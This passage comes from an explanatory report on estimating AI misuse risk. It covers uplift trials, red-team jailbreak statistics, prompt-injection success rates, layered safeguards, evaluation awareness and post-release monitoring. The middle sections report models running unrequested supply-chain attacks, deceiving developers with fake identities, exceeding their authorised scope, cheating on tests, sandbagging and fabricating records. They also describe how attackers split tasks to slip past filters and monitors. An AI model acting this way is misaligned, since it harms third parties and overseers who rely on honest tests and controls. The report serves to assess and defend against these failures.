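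There were some signs that the language models helped. The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where it was 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent. This group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. To get a more precise estimate, the team combined the five tasks in a *post-hoc* analysis, which it had not planned in advance. The team estimated that language models multiply the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the probability that they help at all at about 86 percent.

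To see how an interval like this affects a risk estimate, suppose a trial with ransomware attackers had produced the same figures. The example's other inputs are unchanged, including the 0.10 chance of success without AI.

| Ratio | Chance with AI | Uplift | Unmitigated risk a year | Residual risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.074 | −0.026 | −$10.4M | −$0.52M |
| 1.42 | 0.142 | 0.042 | $16.8M | $0.84M |
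| 2.62 | 0.262 | 0.162 | $64.8M | $3.24M |

The negative figures mean that AI would make the attackers less successful. An assessor might reasonably use zero instead. The upper figure matters more. With a limit of $1 million a year, the risk is acceptable if the ratio is at most 1.5. The central estimate is just below that limit, but the interval extends far above it, so the trial would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many participants, which would be difficult because each has to attend 39 four-hour sessions.

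The 2.62 figure is also not a safe upper limit for newer models. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the transcripts suggest that the models' mistakes held people back. In the DNA task, for example, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A model that made fewer such mistakes could give equally skilled participants more help. Experienced users might also get better answers than the participants, who had four hours of training in using language models. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker may not have. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology benchmarks had not turned novices into competent virologists by August 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about a model released a year later.

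### Why a rate in a scenario is not a rate in use

In September 2026 AISI reported a test of whether GPT-6 Astra, given a security exercise in a simulated environment, would attack software outside the permitted scope. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker tampers with software that other people build into their own products, so the damage can spread widely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, unrequested, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

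AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, so these figures don't describe the released product. They also apply only to situations like the one that AISI designed. For use by real customers, the calculation is closer to this:

attacks per task = share of tasks like the scenario × attack rate in the scenario × share of attacks that the controls miss

If one task in 100,000 resembles AISI's scenario and the controls miss one attack in ten, about three of Astra's attacks would get past the controls in every 10 million tasks. If one task in 1,000 resembles the scenario, the figure rises to about three in every 100,000. AISI measured only how often Astra attempts an attack in the scenario. A full estimate would also include attacks in other kinds of task.

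The details of the scenario also affect the middle term. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person who answered "no" might have stopped some of these attacks. Sol never asked, so a stricter reply could not have influenced it. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local systems were in scope.

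Even the ranking of the two models depends on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a different result from OpenAI: Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office work. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI found in July that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of cyber tests, where cheating meant taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the goal.

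Sol's rate is 6.3, 12.6 or 48 percent, depending on the scenario and on which actions count. These figures don't contradict one another, but none can be used in a risk estimate as "the probability that Sol misbehaves". A designed scenario is more useful for discovering that a behaviour is possible and for retesting after the developer tries to correct that behaviour.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to appear in a test

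Some behaviour is so rare that a test will probably miss it. If a developer gets no harmful answers to 1,000 test requests, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, since a model with that rate has a 5 percent chance of producing none. At that rate, a billion similar requests would lead to about three million harmful answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same requests by estimating each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that produced a harmless answer in the test may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. With many requests, some will have much higher probabilities than the rest, and those account for much of the risk.

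The method forecasts how high these probabilities will go. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p, which is zero when a harmful answer is certain and larger when it is less likely, tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others:

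| One request in | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.021 |

Each value of −ln p is three quarters of the one above it. The riskiest of the first 1,000 requests produced a harmful answer about 0.1 percent of the time, and the developer would expect the riskiest of 100,000 to do so about 2 percent of the time. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test rather than to two points.

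Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is too imprecise to compare closely with a limit, but much better than assuming the failure rate is zero because no failures were observed. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of requests.

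Many small probabilities can also add up. If 10,000 requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. A developer who looked only for requests that reliably produce harmful answers would overlook this risk.

The forecasts assume that later requests are of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers reword refused requests or customers find new uses for the model. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests a popular service handles. They tested for behaviour such as power-seeking with multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does in a long task with real tools.

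### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a similar model in use can make its tests more realistic by reusing that model's conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next answer, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were a random sample of eligible traffic, the share of bad answers in the test was a forecast of the share after release.

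For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before comparing them with the results from actual use. They also made the comparison for earlier releases. Among the types of banned content whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

Replay was less successful at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search for information. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test system and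 the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if they had reproduced the real system exactly.

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, because it may edit files or contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitated responses for real ones 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, a matching copy of the code and other reference material, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing.

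Replaying old conversations is unlikely to catch rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have about a 10 percent chance of including it. Old conversations also contain few examples of things that users couldn't do with the old model, so replay is weakest as a test of the new model's added capabilities.

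### When the model recognises the test

Replay also has the advantage of looking less like a test. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may change how the model behaves. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, depending on the type, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

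The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it notices a test, leading the developer to underestimate the risk. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of this kind. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts.

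Tests can also overstate the probability of bad behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases in real use.

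The model's success apparently depended on what it took the test to be about. It succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it supposed that the warning was a trick to see whether it would resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then checked this with an experiment. Telling the model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised the success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it. The size of the gap may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered only six models and its tests only roughly matched real situations. Still, the study is a good reason not to apply a standard correction that assumes models always behave better in tests.

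OpenAI returned to this problem in a December 2026 post. As Infobae describes it, each generation of models gets better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A test that was realistic enough to fool one model may therefore be obvious to the next, and a difference between their scores may partly reflect the newer model recognizing the test. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search aggressively for failures. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records, but RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the searches don't show how often such failures occur in use.

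Capability tests have a related problem called *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. Because the researchers had asked for this, the result doesn't show that Astra tends to do it unprompted. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also considers in its 2026 Risk Report whether a model might sandbag on its own initiative, for instance to improve its chances of release. Anthropic adds that models may recognise tests more often than its measurements detect.

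Sandbagging would make the estimated uplift too low, and repeating the test wouldn't correct the error. A developer who relies on a low score needs separate evidence that the model could not do better, such as an equally low score after the model is trained further to succeed at the same tasks.

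## How well do the controls work, alone and together?

In the ransomware example, 10 percent of attackers get past the developer's blocking, and half of those escape detection. A real developer has to measure these rates, which matter most when tests have already shown that the model can help attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. An *inability* safety case argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model has the capability, the developer needs a *control* safety case, which must show that the controls keep people from using that capability.

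### What to measure

The simplest measure of a control is the share of harmful attempts it stops, which engineers call *recall*. The blocking in the example has a recall of 90 percent. This figure depends heavily on who makes the attempts, because a filter may stop nearly every crude request and hardly any from someone who has studied it for a week. Testers therefore also measure *effort*, the time or money it takes to defeat the control.

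Recall means little without the rate of *false alarms*, the share of harmless requests that a control stops or flags, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but is useless. Scale AI's *Fortress* test pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. It scores each model separately on harmful answers and on refusals of harmless requests.

*Coverage* is the share of a system's use that a control applies to. *Response time* is the time between detecting a problem and stopping it. If a monitor flags an attacker on the second day but nobody closes the account until the twentieth, the attacker may already have everything they need.

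Developers often publish only some of these measures. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. Most current evaluations examine model-level safeguards and leave out some others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. The report recommends publishing false-alarm rates and evaluating safeguards separately for each major way the model is offered, since protections may differ between platforms.

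### How developers test safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under which assumptions. In the ransomware example, the requirement might be that no more than 5 percent of criminal gangs obtain usable help. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they are enough, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check the developer's evidence.

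The list of safeguards should include three kinds. *Access safeguards*, such as identity checks, keep attackers out of the system. *System safeguards*, such as filters, stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of it. *Maintenance safeguards*, such as a routine for repairing the filters, keep the others effective over time.

Much of the evidence comes from *red teams*, people who try to defeat the safeguards on the developer's behalf. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes testing controls both individually and all together. A test of one filter shows where that filter is weak, while a combined test can reveal failures that occur even when each control works correctly by itself. Many developers give red teams at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, for example by letting them send requests faster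 than a customer could. This tends to make estimates of the controls' effectiveness cautious, although a small team may still miss a trick that thousands of outsiders would find.

Red teams call a successful attempt a *break* or a *jailbreak*. Counting breaks treats a trick that yields one mildly useful answer the same as one that unlocks everything the model can do. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a scale the forum has drafted to separate them. The scale rates a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Capability gain matters most, and a zero there means the attacker could have done as well with existing tools. If existing tools improve, the same jailbreak might get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026 even if the safeguards haven't improved.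 The forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could use the time its red team took to defeat the safeguards to estimate how much risk remains. The paper considers novices, defined as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts a novice's effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

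Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm. Red-team members try to get useful answers to these requests from the protected model, and the developer records how many each member has obtained after each hour of work. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

Constant account bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. Red-team members keep their accounts, but the developer adds a time penalty to their score each time they would have been banned. A different team estimates the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

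The next step works out how this delay affects an attacker's chance of success. In simplified form,

chance of success after (r/Q + E) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

where r is the number of requests the attacker makes, Q is the number he would make per day without safeguards, and E is the time he spends evading the safeguards for those r requests. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 90 requests and makes three a day. With an unprotected model he finishes in 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, he reaches the same point on day 90.

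Many people would give up before then. Suppose 100 people start, and anyone who finishes has a 10 percent chance of success:

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 180 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50 | 5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 15 | 1.5 |

The assistant adds 4.5 successes without safeguards and 1 with them. Multiplying each number by the damage per success gives the added risk. If the red team later finds a method that cuts the evasion time from 60 days to 15, the developer can recalculate the risk immediately. In the full model, the chance of success rises gradually with time, and experts estimate how long people would persist.

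This approach accounts for the fact that a filter with excellent recall may hardly reduce the risk if a patient person can defeat it in an afternoon. But it depends on guesses about how long criminals would persist, for which there may be little evidence. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that AI affects the risk only through time, and that attempts are independent. They accept that some assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values. They warn that too much caution would make an evaluation repeatedly indicate a danger that isn't there.

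### What repetition does to a small failure rate

Red teams often report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists this figure for attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, it was 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

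An attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 percent chance, the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

At a success rate of 5.7 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would be about 95 percent. But attempts are rarely independent, because an attacker who has failed 20 times may be trying variations of one idea against a defence that stops all of them. Suppose that 10 percent of attackers have an approach that works 14 percent of the time, and the other 90 percent have one that never works. The average success rate is still 1.4 percent per attempt, but after 50 attempts each, only about 10 percent of the attackers have succeeded.

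Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to break AI models for prizes, suggest a similar pattern. In one set of figures on the tracker, 2.8 percent of 5.7 million messages produced a break. If every message had the same independent chance, a participant who sent 100 messages would have a 94 percent chance of at least one break. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 produced a break. Some of the others probably sent very few messages, and some models are harder to break than others, but the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each. Skill, or one good method used many times, explains this concentration of breaks better than luck does.

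A few tests directly measure the effect of repeated attempts at *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two later ones. The last column shows the results expected if the attempts were independent.

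| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the success rate in every row, slightly after 10 attempts and greatly after 100. The measured risk still rises with repeated attempts, and for Opus 5 it rose tenfold over 15 attempts. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate grows with repeated attempts.

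Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk. Attackers learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first, and they can buy or copy a method that someone else has perfected. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. An assessor therefore shouldn't use the 51 percent figure as an estimate for real attackers, though it is a useful warning against reading 1.4 percent as "almost never".

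### When no test attack succeeds

The earlier bound of 3 in 1,000, for a test of 1,000 requests with no harmful answers, comes from the *rule of three*. If n independent random tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which gives a bound of about 2.3 percent.

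The rule works for a factory that inspects 300 randomly chosen bolts, because the bolts it sells come from the same batch. It works less well for the browser test, unless the 129 scenarios are a random sample of those customers will meet. It can fail completely against an attacker who searches for weaknesses. If one request in a million defeats a filter, 300 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that request can keep using it, with a filter failure rate close to 100 percent.

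Tests by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, illustrate the difference. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes attacks on leading models that combined publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations (about 2 percent) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of 500 combinations guided by experts (about 46 percent). A bound calculated from the random attacks would have been far too low for an expert attacker.

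Neither search found any universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the random attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the rate of universal jailbreaks. This bound applies only to further random combinations of the same techniques, not to attacks that use a new one. FAR.AI treats its standard as a minimum.

FAR.AI also reports effort in dollars, which is easier to use in a risk estimate. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the other two models, the search had cost more than $14,200 without finding one. Whether that cost is a sufficient deterrent depends on the attacker. It would deter a bored teenager, but a gang that expects hundreds of thousands of dollars from one ransomware victim might consider it a reasonable investment.

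### When the same attackers get past both layers

The 50 percent escape rate in the ransomware example has to come from attackers who have already got past the blocking, but a developer can easily measure the wrong group. Suppose that the 20 attackers who get past the blocking are skilled and escape detection 90 percent of the time, while the other 180 would escape it 46 percent of the time. A test of detection on all 200 attackers would correctly report that about half escape. But the blocking has already stopped the 180, so the relevant figure is 90 percent:

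200 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.72 extra successes a year

This is 80 percent more than the original 0.4. The expected loss rises from $0.8 million to $1.44 million, above the $1 million limit used earlier, even though each control performs as well as it did in its own test.

Two layers can also share a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can get past a language model used as a filter by dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across several accounts. Spreading the task could also defeat a monitor that flags suspicious accounts, since no single account would look suspicious. A human reviewer who sees the same fragments might miss the pattern too.

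Anthropic's published results for attacks on browser agents show how much the value of a layer can vary. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The older safeguards reduced the success rate from 13.8 to 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, a cut of 22 percent, but only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, a cut of 5 percent. Perhaps the safeguards mainly caught attacks that Opus 4.5 already resisted. The difference could also be partly chance, as each figure comes from only about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The improved safeguards cut the rate by more than 80 percent for both models, so an assessor can't assume that the overlap between a model's own resistance and an added layer will stay the same from one design to the next.

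Testing detection only on attempts that got past blocking solves this problem but leaves less data. If 20 of 200 red-team attempts get past blocking and detection catches 10 of those, the 95 percent interval for the share that escape detection is about 27 to 73 percent. In the example, that means between 0.22 and 0.58 extra successes a year. The $1 million limit corresponds to 0.5, which is within that range, so even a well-designed test with 200 attempts may not show whether the risk is acceptable.

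### Use that no control covers

So far the example has assumed that both controls apply to everyone. Suppose instead that 5 percent of use has neither blocking nor detection, perhaps because one business customer reaches the model through an older connection. If the attackers are spread evenly, 5 percent of them face no controls:

0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.78 extra successes a year

The unprotected 5 percent of use contributes more than half of the total. Even perfect controls on the other 95 percent would leave 0.4 successes a year. To meet the $1 million limit with the existing controls, the developer would have to cover about 98.7 percent of use.

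| Situation | Extra successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.4 | 33% | $0.8M |
| 90% of those past the blocking escape detection | 0.72 | 51% | $1.44M |
| 5% of use has neither control | 0.78 | 54% | $1.56M |
| Both problems | 1.08 | 66% | $2.17M |

Attackers are unlikely to stay evenly spread if they learn where the gap is. If half of them move to the unprotected connection, the total rises to 4.2 successes a year, even though that connection may carry only about 5 percent of all use. An assessor needs to estimate what share of harmful attempts each control covers, and ordinary traffic figures may be a poor guide. Testing the protected version can't reveal the problem. The red team would have to know about the unprotected connection and try it.

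### Controls that create new risks

A filter that blocks questions about break-in code may also stop a hospital's security staff from finding and fixing a flaw before criminals use it. Monitoring creates a privacy risk, because the records that help investigators find attackers contain private conversations that a thief or a careless employee could expose.

False alarms can make detection worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the service has a million customers and enough staff to review 2,500 flagged accounts a year. The monitor flags 10 of the 20 attackers who get past the blocking, along with 2,000 innocent customers. Staff can review all the flagged accounts in time, so the 10 attackers who weren't flagged escape, as in the original example.

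The developer then makes the monitor more sensitive. It now flags 15 of the 20 attackers but also 20,000 innocent customers. Staff can review only about one in eight of the flagged accounts, so if they pick at random, they stop about 2 attackers instead of 10. The other 18 continue, and the expected number of extra successes rises from 0.4 to 0.72 a year. A report on the monitor alone would show that its recall had improved from 50 to 75 percent.

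Reviewing the most suspicious accounts first would help. The developer could also suspend every flagged account automatically, but that would lock out 20,000 innocent people. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but that manual review is slow and hard to expand. An assessor therefore needs to know how many alerts staff can handle and how long each one goes unreviewed, as well as how often the alerts are correct.

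### Controls that weaken

A control can become less effective when the model changes. For example, a *probe* is a small classifier that checks a model's internal calculations for signs of harmful activity. These calculations differ between models, so developers generally have to retrain the probe for each new version. Refusal training can also weaken if a customer trains the model further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it.

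Attackers can weaken a control even if the product doesn't change, because one person may publish a bypass that others can use. Clymer and colleagues prepare for this by continuing the red-team exercise after release. Their hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks, buys others on black markets, and updates its filters every 24 hours. The team also simulates a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In one example, the estimated risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. A developer that restores the safeguards or restricts access within one month would stay below the limit.

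That margin depends on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle attacks that need only a few requests or a few days. The ransomware example may be one of these, because a criminal might need the model for a single evening to repair his break-in code. Suppose a published method defeats both controls once a year, and everyone who attacks during that time uses it. If the developer takes a month to respond, the expected number of extra successes over the year is

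(1/12) × 8 + (11/12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.03

It is about 0.55 with a one-week response and about 0.42 with a one-day response. To keep the expected loss below $1 million, the developer would have to close the gap within about five days. That includes the time needed to notice that someone has found the method, which may be longer than the repair time.

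## What does monitoring after release add to the estimate?

Before a model's release, most of the figures in an estimate like the ransomware example come from tests, expert guesses or older crime records. After release, the developer can start replacing some of them with records of what people actually do. These records can quickly correct figures for everyday events, such as attempts to get past a filter, but they are much less informative about rare disasters.

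### Integration, use and harm

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) divides the evidence into three kinds. *Integration* information covers which companies build a model into their products, and in which industries. *Usage* information covers what people do with those products. *Impact and incident* information covers the effects on people and society, including near misses, in which something went wrong but caused no harm.

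Each kind can revise different parts of the ransomware estimate:

| Evidence | Who is likely to hold it | What it can revise |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | The developer, cloud hosts and companies that build on the model | The share of use that the controls cover |
| Usage | Whoever runs the service and keeps its logs | The number of attackers, and the shares that get past blocking and detection |
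| Impact and incidents | Victims, insurers, police and incident databases | The success rate of real attacks, and the loss from each |

Usage information can also change the severity estimate. In the 2024 paper's example, many companies use the same few AI systems to screen job applications. If one of those systems is biased, dozens of employers may reject the same applicant, rather than just one.

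No one is likely to hold all three kinds. The developer may see a criminal asking for help with break-in code without learning whether the attack worked. The victim knows that it worked but not whether the criminal used AI. To connect the two, an investigator needs records from both. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore recommends keeping enough data to trace the inputs, outputs and interactions that led to an incident, and enough evidence to work out its scope, duration and severity later. This is difficult to plan because it may be unclear beforehand which measurements will matter.

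### Why the records are hard to use

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4, describes the practical difficulties. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

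They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure runs reliably, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it follows the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. The ransomware estimate depends mostly on security monitoring. But a filter that catches less after an update is no longer working as intended, which puts the failure in the first category, where a security team may not be looking.

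People at the workshops said they had no standards to monitor against, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Rao and colleagues found that each database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, so an assessor can't simply add up their counts.

Another participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. That can distort estimates of both probability and severity. In the earlier example, 99 percent of successful attacks cost $1 million and 1 percent cost $101 million. If there were 1,000 attacks and newspapers reported all 10 of the huge ones but only 99 of the 990 ordinary ones, an analyst who relied on the newspapers would count 109 attacks with a mean loss of about $10 million. The true figures are 1,000 attacks and a mean loss of $2 million.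 The analyst would underestimate the number of attacks by a factor of about nine, overestimate the mean loss by a factor of about five, and put the total loss at roughly half its true value.

The NIST report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common or serious each difficulty is. Its workshops also predate some of the monitoring that developers described in 2026.

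### Updating the share that gets past the blocking

Even with useful records, the developer still has to decide how much they should change the estimate. *Bayesian updating* is a rule for deciding this. The assessor lists the possible values of a figure and weights each by how plausible it seems. When evidence arrives, the assessor multiplies each weight by the probability of seeing that evidence if the value were true, then rescales the weights so they add up to 100 percent.

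Suppose that either 10 or 20 percent of serious attempts get past the blocking, and that the two seem equally plausible. The developer examines 10 attempts and finds that 2 got past. That result has a 19 percent chance if the true share is 10 percent and a 30 percent chance if it is 20 percent. The probability that the true share is 20 percent therefore rises from 50 percent to 30/(19 + 30), or about 61 percent. If the developer had examined 100 attempts and found that 20 got past, it would have risen to about 99 percent.

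The share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Assessors often describe their belief about it with a *beta distribution*, a curve set by two numbers that work like counts. Beta(2, 18) has the same weight as a record of 20 attempts in which 2 got past the blocking and 18 did not. Its mean is 2/20, or 10 percent, as in the ransomware example, and it gives a 95 percent probability that the share is between about 1 and 26 percent.

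Now the logs from the first months show 100 serious attempts, of which 20 got past. The assessor adds the new counts to the old ones:

(2 + 20) / (20 + 100) = 22/120 ≈ 18 percent

200 × 0.183 × 0.50 × 0.04 ≈ 0.73 extra successes a year

The remaining risk has risen from 0.4 to about 0.73 successes a year, and the expected loss from $0.8 million to almost $1.5 million. The chance of at least one extra success in a year has gone up from 33 to 52 percent.

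The range has also narrowed, to between about 12 and 26 percent. With the other inputs fixed, the expected loss exceeds the $1 million limit if more than 12.5 percent of attackers get past the blocking. The assessor would have put the probability of exceeding the limit at about 29 percent before seeing the logs, and about 96 percent afterwards. If the logs are a fair sample, the developer now has strong reason to improve the blocking.

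The new mean is 18 percent rather than 20 because it still includes the original belief, weighted by the evidence behind it. If the 10 percent had come from 200 relevant test attempts rather than the equivalent of 20, the new mean would be 40/300, or about 13 percent, and the remaining risk would be about 0.53 successes a year. The assessor should fix this weight before looking at the logs, because afterwards it would be easy to choose one that keeps the estimate under the limit. Old tests should also count for less if attackers have since changed their methods.

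### Attempts that never reach the count

A sample of 100 attempts from the logs will probably include too few successful ones, particularly those by the most careful attackers. A blocked attempt leaves a clear record, but the developer can count an attempt that gets past the blocking only if someone later recognises it as harmful.

In the example, half of the attackers who get past the blocking also escape detection. If that is true of the attempts in the sample, the 20 that the developer found are only half of the real number. There were 40, along with the 80 that the blocking stopped. The updated mean is then

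(2 + 40) / (20 + 120) = 30 percent

and the remaining risk is 1.2 extra successes a year, three times the original estimate. This correction treats the 50 percent as exact. If the detection rate is itself a guess, the range of results should be wider.

Security researchers and curious teenagers also set off filters. Counting their attempts as attacks can make the blocking look better than it is if they fail, or worse if they succeed. Repeated attempts also cause a problem, because the estimate depends on the share of *attackers* who get past. If one persistent criminal accounts for 15 of the 20 successes, the logs contain much less information than 100 independent attempts would. The developer should group attempts by attacker as far as it can, although one person may use several accounts.

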